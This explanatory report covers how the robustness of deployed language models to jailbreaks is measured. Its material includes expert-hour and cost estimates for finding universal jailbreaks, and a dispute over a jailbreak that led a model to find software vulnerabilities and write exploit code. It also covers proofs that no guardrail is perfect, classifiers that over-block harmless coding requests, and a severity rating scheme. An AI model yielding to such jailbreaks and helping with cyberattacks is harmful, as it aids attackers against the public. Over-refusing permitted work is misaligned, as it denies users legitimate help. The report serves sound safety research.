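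The word "exponentially" is too strong if the attacker can retry, which is why bans matter. Suppose each attempt at a turn succeeds 90% of the time. If a ban prevents retries after a failure, the chance of completing 50 turns is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%. But an attacker who can repeat a failed turn needs only $50/0.9$, or about 56, attempts on average to complete all 50.

A universal jailbreak weakens the argument further, because the attacker doesn't need a new jailbreak for each turn. According to the security company Penligent, the GPT-5.6 system card also reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of pre-launch testing, some within hours. These jailbreaks worked throughout long tasks. OpenAI says it blocked the specific attacks, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

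The re-test results are not a sound basis for ranking the defences, as Nasr and colleagues acknowledge, because the benchmarks and protected models differ and the Data Sentinel figure measures accuracy rather than attack success. They followed each defence's original test procedure where possible, which makes the results harder to compare with one another but easier to compare with the developers' own claims.

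### Hours of expert work

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, gives some of the few outside figures on how long it takes to break the safeguards of deployed systems. It compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed about 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak that got the first model to answer biological misuse requests. Breaking the second model's safeguards took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new universal jailbreak.

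AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by then. Progress was uneven because basic public jailbreaks still worked on some recent models and attackers could often get answers to requests outside biology much more easily. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. In data from a public competition, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much work companies put into their safeguards.

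In 2026, AISI's testers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. The Decoder reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. The times of six hours for cyberattacks and seven for biology do not show a trend, because they come from tests of different models with different kinds of request.

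An ordinary attacker might need much longer. For tests of its biological safeguards, OpenAI gave AISI unreleased prototypes, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and access to its safety monitors' reasoning. It also switched off some protections so testers could examine others separately. The published hours therefore measure how quickly skilled people with inside help can find a weakness. They are not directly comparable with the totals for Anthropic's bounties, which include the hours of everyone who failed.

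Automation also makes hours of human work a less stable measure. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes how AISI's team used an algorithm to send a chatbot thousands of prompts until it answered a request about a biological weapon. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Such attacks need little human time but many queries, so their success may depend on how quickly a company notices them.

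### Models that resisted a broad search

Some recent systems have withstood large outside tests. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a study by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, built 1,500 attacks from 67 jailbreak techniques. They combined techniques at random for 1,000 of the attacks, and an experienced red-teamer put together the other 500. They ran every attack against leading models, using requests about cyberattacks and four groups of weapons. An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one of these five domains.

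| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |

The $14,200 figure comes from FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It is a statistical lower limit on the cost of this search, and it assumes the attacker has FAR.AI's tools. An attacker with a better method might pay less.

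The large gap between the models is convincing because all four faced the same attacks. It shows that developers can block many public techniques, even when they are combined. But Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target's answers, because running them at this scale would have cost too much. They note that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models. The test that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol passed was therefore very broad but static.

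The random attacks also covered only a tiny part of the more than 100 million possible combinations. If the sample was representative, zero successes in 1,000 random draws are compatible with up to about 0.3% of combinations working, or roughly 300,000 in 100 million. This is the same calculation as for MixAT's 40 requests.

The automated grading made the test for a universal jailbreak stricter than it looks. In a check against human labels, the graders missed 23.6% of successful answers and wrongly counted 2.3% of unsuccessful ones as successes. If these error rates applied throughout, a jailbreak would need a true success rate $r$ that satisfies

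$$0.764\,r + 0.023\,(1-r) \ge 0.75 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r \ge 98\%$$

The graders missed 33% of successes in biology, so even a perfect jailbreak would score only 67% there on average. They probably miss fewer answers from the strongest jailbreaks, since ten attacks passed the biology threshold on the older Grok 4.3. Still, an attack that worked on most requests could have gone uncounted on any of the models.

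The results for GPT-5.5 show how much finding a jailbreak can depend on how testers search. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak in this model either, although AISI's experts had earlier found one in six hours. OpenAI's updates may have blocked that jailbreak in the meantime, so the two results do not contradict each other. But a static test after the updates cannot establish that the same experts would now fail to find one.

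### What a failed search is worth

One genuinely successful attack refutes the claim that a defence stops all attacks of that kind. A failed attack is weaker evidence, because it supports the claim only to the extent that the attacker's search would have found a weakness if there was one.

Bayes' rule makes this precise. Let $\pi$ be the probability, before the test, that no working attack exists, and let $q$ be the probability that the search finds an attack if one does exist. After a failed search, the probability that the system is robust is

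$$\frac{\pi}{\pi + (1-\pi)(1-q)}$$

Suppose $\pi$ is 10%. A search with no chance of success leaves it at 10%, however many prompts the testers send. A failed search raises it to 26% if $q = 0.69$ and to 69% if $q = 0.95$. A single genuine success reduces it to zero.

Testers can roughly estimate $q$ by running their search on systems that others have already broken. The value of 0.69 comes from the October 2025 re-test, in which the automated search beat 69% of the scenarios that people had beaten. A stronger system would probably have a lower $q$, because its remaining weaknesses are harder to find.

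Claims about how much effort an attack takes need a different standard of evidence. If a company claims only that breaking its system takes an expert several days, a jailbreak found in six hours refutes the claim, but one that took two weeks does not. Nasr and colleagues tested claims of near-zero attack success that set no limit on the attacker's effort, so almost any reliable attack was enough to refute them. They checked apparent successes by hand because an automated attacker can learn to exploit errors in the scoring.

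Developers still report both kinds of test. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra separately describes regression tests, which check that the model resists jailbreaks from earlier testing, and new rounds of automated attacks. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's own set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

GPT-5.6 Sol is also one of two models in which Timm's team found no universal jailbreak. The 59% probably reflects the model's own refusals, while FAR.AI tested the whole service, including its classifiers. The two tests also used different jailbreaks and counted success differently, so neither figure alone is enough to judge how long the deployed system would resist a determined attacker.

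## Fable 5 and the demand for a model that cannot be jailbroken

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government restricted access to it because researchers at Amazon had found a way past its safeguards. Earlier that month, about 100,000 attempts on very similar safeguards had produced no universal jailbreak. The dispute was largely about how much one narrow jailbreak should count against a model that resists most attacks.

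### The order and the jailbreak behind it

The government applied export controls to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards that only selected partners could use. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order required the company to cut off foreign nationals inside and outside the United States. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that this included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone.

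PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* traces the order to Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, who told White House officials about the jailbreak that same day. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

Anthropic answered that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, less capable models such as Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same exploit code, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the government's report on the jailbreak at Anthropic's request, without pay. Willison (2026) quotes an *Atlantic* article in which she describes Fable's behaviour as "the model working as intended" for defenders, who need help finding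 and patching bugs.

This is good evidence that the outputs in the report were not dangerous, but weaker evidence that the technique itself is not dangerous. A method that exposes routine bugs might, with more work, also expose bugs that only the strongest models can find. Anthropic says the technique revealed no such capability.

The design of the classifiers also affects what counts as a jailbreak. Anthropic designed them to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. Someone can therefore get past them without getting anything harmful, and Anthropic says Amazon's finding was a case of this. A wider margin makes dangerous answers less likely, but it also creates more ways to "jailbreak" the model into doing something harmless.

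### What the government wanted

Accounts of the government's demands differ. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that before the order, Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* (2026). By his account, the government wanted one repair, and he thought the matter would be easy to resolve.

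Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites an official who said that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration, which wanted to make sure the government's own security systems were ready. Another person called this "a de-facto licensing regime".

Withdrawing a model over one narrow jailbreak comes close in practice to demanding a model that cannot be jailbroken, because testers will almost certainly find other jailbreaks. Neither account describes an explicit demand for such a model. Anthropic replied that making any model fully robust is "probably impossible", and that it expected many minor jailbreaks of its models and a few harmful ones.

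The dispute ended after Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Anthropic also agreed to closer government oversight, promising government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and prompt notice of significant jailbreaks.

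According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre examined the safeguards from before and after the repair and judged both extremely strong. If so, the government suspended a model whose safeguards its own experts rated highly.

### A proof borrowed from Gödel

On the day Fable 5 came out, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publicised a mathematical proof by Apostol Vassilev, one of its senior scientists, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof first appeared in a preprint, *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), and then in the May 2026 issue of *IEEE Security & Privacy*.

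Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent, finite set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Vassilev uses a later version by Gregory Chaitin, which concerns the shortest computer program that can output a given string. The proof has three premises:

- Prompts can be of any length, so there are infinitely many.
- The policy blocks an infinite set of prompts, $\Gamma$, because adding harmless text to a blocked prompt produces a longer one that is just as harmful.
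- The guardrails work by computation. They act as a checker that accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of it.

Now take a prompt $x$ from $\Gamma$ and a number $n$, and consider the statement

$$T(x): \text{ every program that outputs } x \text{ is longer than } n \text{ bits}$$

The argument then goes as follows:

1. There are fewer than $2^{n+1}$ programs of at most $n$ bits, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since $\Gamma$ is infinite, $T(x)$ is true for infinitely many of its prompts.
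2. Write a program that tries every prompt in $\Gamma$ with every possible proof, in order of length. It outputs the first $x$ for which the checker accepts a proof of $T(x)$.
3. This program has a fixed part plus about $\log_2 n$ bits to store $n$. If the fixed part takes 1,000 bits and $n$ is 10,000, the whole program takes about 1,014 bits.
4. If the program ever output a prompt, that prompt would have a program far shorter than 10,000 bits, and $T(x)$ would be false. The checker accepts only true statements, so the program must search forever. Infinitely many statements $T(x)$ are therefore true, but the checker can never verify any of them.

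Vassilev concludes from this that some adversarial prompts will get past any policy and jailbreak the model, but this does not follow. The unprovable statement is about how briefly a program can describe a prompt, and a filter can block the prompt without this information. $\Gamma$ is also defined as the set of prompts that the policy blocks, so the proof does not identify any prompt that gets through. Step 2 assumes a procedure for telling which prompts belong to $\Gamma$, and that procedure could serve as the filter.

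### Perfect filters and useful ones

A filter that blocks every prompt cannot be jailbroken, so an impossibility theorem must also require the filter to let harmless material through. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove such a theorem for filters on a model's output. If a model can produce any text, a filter can block every forbidden text and pass every permitted one only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can always correctly determine in finite time whether a text is permitted.

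A perfect filter would provide the required algorithm. To find out whether a text is forbidden, one could run the model on every possible prompt, with every possible random choice, until it produced that text, and then check whether the filter blocked it.

An algorithm can always tell whether a text breaks a ban on certain phrases, but generally not whether it breaks a ban on code that does something harmful when it runs. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can tell for every program whether it will ever stop. Since a program can perform a harmful action only after some other computation finishes, an algorithm that could always identify harmful programs could also tell whether that computation stops. For a policy like this, any filter that blocks all forbidden texts must also block infinitely many permitted ones. This supports a narrower version of NIST's claim, that stopping every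 attack requires some over-refusal.

Vassilev offers a second proof for real models, which accept only prompts of limited length. This limit makes the set of possible prompts finite, so every prompt could in principle be labelled as allowed or forbidden. The difficulty is the amount of computation, and Vassilev points out that no organisation could test every prompt that fits into a modern model.

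Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, prove that an AI agent's safety becomes decidable once its memory and running time are limited. The problem is still PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows an efficient general method for solving such problems. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, studies a gatekeeper that must approve programs before they run. With a time limit, the gatekeeper can always reach the right answer, but for some programs this takes about as long as running them up to the limit.

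### What the theorems leave open

None of these results shows how hard it is to find a working jailbreak. A filter is imperfect whether an amateur could write a successful prompt in ten minutes or every computer on Earth would need a century to find one. Vassilev notes that the proof gives attackers no recipe, and Amer and colleagues note that theirs sets no minimum for the average error rate. Pérez-Acle ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and found that the difficult cases came from adversarial design and were not typical. This is only mildly reassuring, because people who write jailbreaks also design their prompts adversarially.

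The theorems also do not account for how harmful a response is. A filter that misses a single prompt is imperfect, whether the model responds with a mild insult or a working cyberattack.

Amer and colleagues therefore recommend against rules that forbid a system from ever producing a kind of content defined by its meaning or effect. They recommend rules that state an acceptable error rate, the conditions of use and the kind of attacker covered. For Fable 5, such a rule might have required that skilled testers with a fixed budget fail to get help with cyberattacks beyond what other available models provide. Amazon's jailbreak would probably not have broken that rule, if Anthropic's comparison with other models is right.

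They also point out that exact enforcement is sometimes possible if a monitor checks an agent's actions instead of its text. For example, a monitor that checks every network connection can reliably stop an agent from contacting a forbidden address, whatever prompt the agent received. Such a monitor would not help against an attacker who copies code from a chat window and runs it elsewhere.

### Raising the attacker's costs

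NIST's announcement sets the goal of making new jailbreaks too expensive for attackers to find, which is more modest than perfect robustness. Vassilev recommends constant red teaming, regular updates against newly discovered prompts, and preparations to limit damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds.

The faster a developer blocks a jailbreak, the more the attacker pays per day of use. Suppose a jailbreak costs $14,200 to find, the lower limit that FAR.AI calculated for its random search against Fable 5. If it works for a year, the attacker pays about $39 per day. If the developer blocks it after two days, the attacker pays $7,100 per day and has to start again.

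Even that would not deter a government or a rich criminal group. FAR.AI's search also failed against GPT-5.6 Sol, but someone has found a universal jailbreak that got the model to help with cyberattacks, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*.

Attackers can also switch models, as *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* emphasises. If several models can do a task, an attacker only has to pay to break the weakest one. FAR.AI's search broke Grok 4.5 for about $58. Stronger safeguards on Fable 5 therefore add little protection for tasks that Grok can do, and matter most for tasks that only the best models can do.

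### Repairing from a few examples

Quick repair is only useful if a developer can block a whole technique after seeing a few examples of it. Peng and colleagues tested this in *Rapid Response* (2024) by having a language model write many variations on each observed jailbreak and training an input classifier on them. With one example of each technique, attack success fell by a factor of more than 240 on attacks of the same kind, and by a factor of more than 15 on attacks that differed more from the examples.

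Later results suggest that such repairs work but can have side effects. When Tehabsim and colleagues gave a detector examples of an attack it had missed, it usually became better at catching that attack but worse at catching others. Anthropic's repair of Fable 5 increased false alarms on ordinary programming work. Anthropic gives no detection rate for modified versions of Amazon's technique that an attacker might try next.

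A developer also has to learn about a jailbreak before fixing it, and AI Frontiers argues that the current reporting system does not work. On 30 June, along with Fable 5's return, Anthropic announced a HackerOne programme for reporting jailbreaks of the model and a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. It plans to start deploying temporary protections against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity.

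### Rating a jailbreak by its consequences

Developers and governments also need to agree on which jailbreaks are urgent. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, published by Tom's Hardware, compares it to CVSS, the standard severity scale for software vulnerabilities. The framework covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It is a draft, open for comments until 21 December, and the Forum advises against relying on it before then.

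Each jailbreak gets four scores from 0 to 3. The first two measure severity and the others measure likelihood.

| Score | 0 means | 3 means |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing models and tools | About as capable as the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target and cannot be adapted | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
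| Ease of deployment | An expert has to guide the model throughout | A novice can carry out an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes a great deal of money, special access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up |

The scores add up to a final rating from low to critical, but capability gain limits how low or high that rating can go. For example, suppose an expert spends a large sum on automated searches and finds a jailbreak that gets a model to attack one type of industrial controller as well as it could without safeguards. The jailbreak works for nothing else. Later, someone publishes a program that automates the jailbreak, and later still, free tools can carry out the same attack.

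| Stage | Capability gain | Capability scope | Ease of deployment | Ease of discovery | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The expert keeps it private | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Someone publishes the program | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Free tools can do the same | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

With the sum alone, the jailbreak would get a higher severity rating at the last stage than at the first, even though by then it gives attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere. Capping the rating based on capability gain avoids this.

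An attack success rate would miss all of these changes. If a test had 200 harmful requests and only one was about this controller, the jailbreak could succeed on at most that one, for a rate of 0.5% at every stage. That looks negligible, even when a novice could use the published program to damage a factory. The rate can also overstate the danger, because a jailbreak could succeed on nearly every request in a test and still provide only information that anyone can find. Kumari reports in *Explained* that Microsoft similarly thinks people should judge real incidents by their consequences and not by the technique.

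The Forum's framework closely resembles a draft that Anthropic published in July after the Fable 5 dispute. Anthropic illustrates the role of capability gain with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then would have been severe, assuming no other tool could have found it. The same jailbreak would get the lowest rating now, because every scanner detects the flaw. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's jailbreak would also have scored zero for capability gain.

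The government might not have accepted that score. The score depends on a comparison with other models that Anthropic carried out itself, and a developer has an interest in giving jailbreaks of its own products a low rating. The comparison also makes each rating depend on other companies' safeguards. If a rival's equally capable model is easy to break, a jailbreak of Fable 5 gets a low score because it adds little to what attackers can already do. Every developer could then cite the others' weak safeguards as a reason not to treat its own jailbreaks as urgent.
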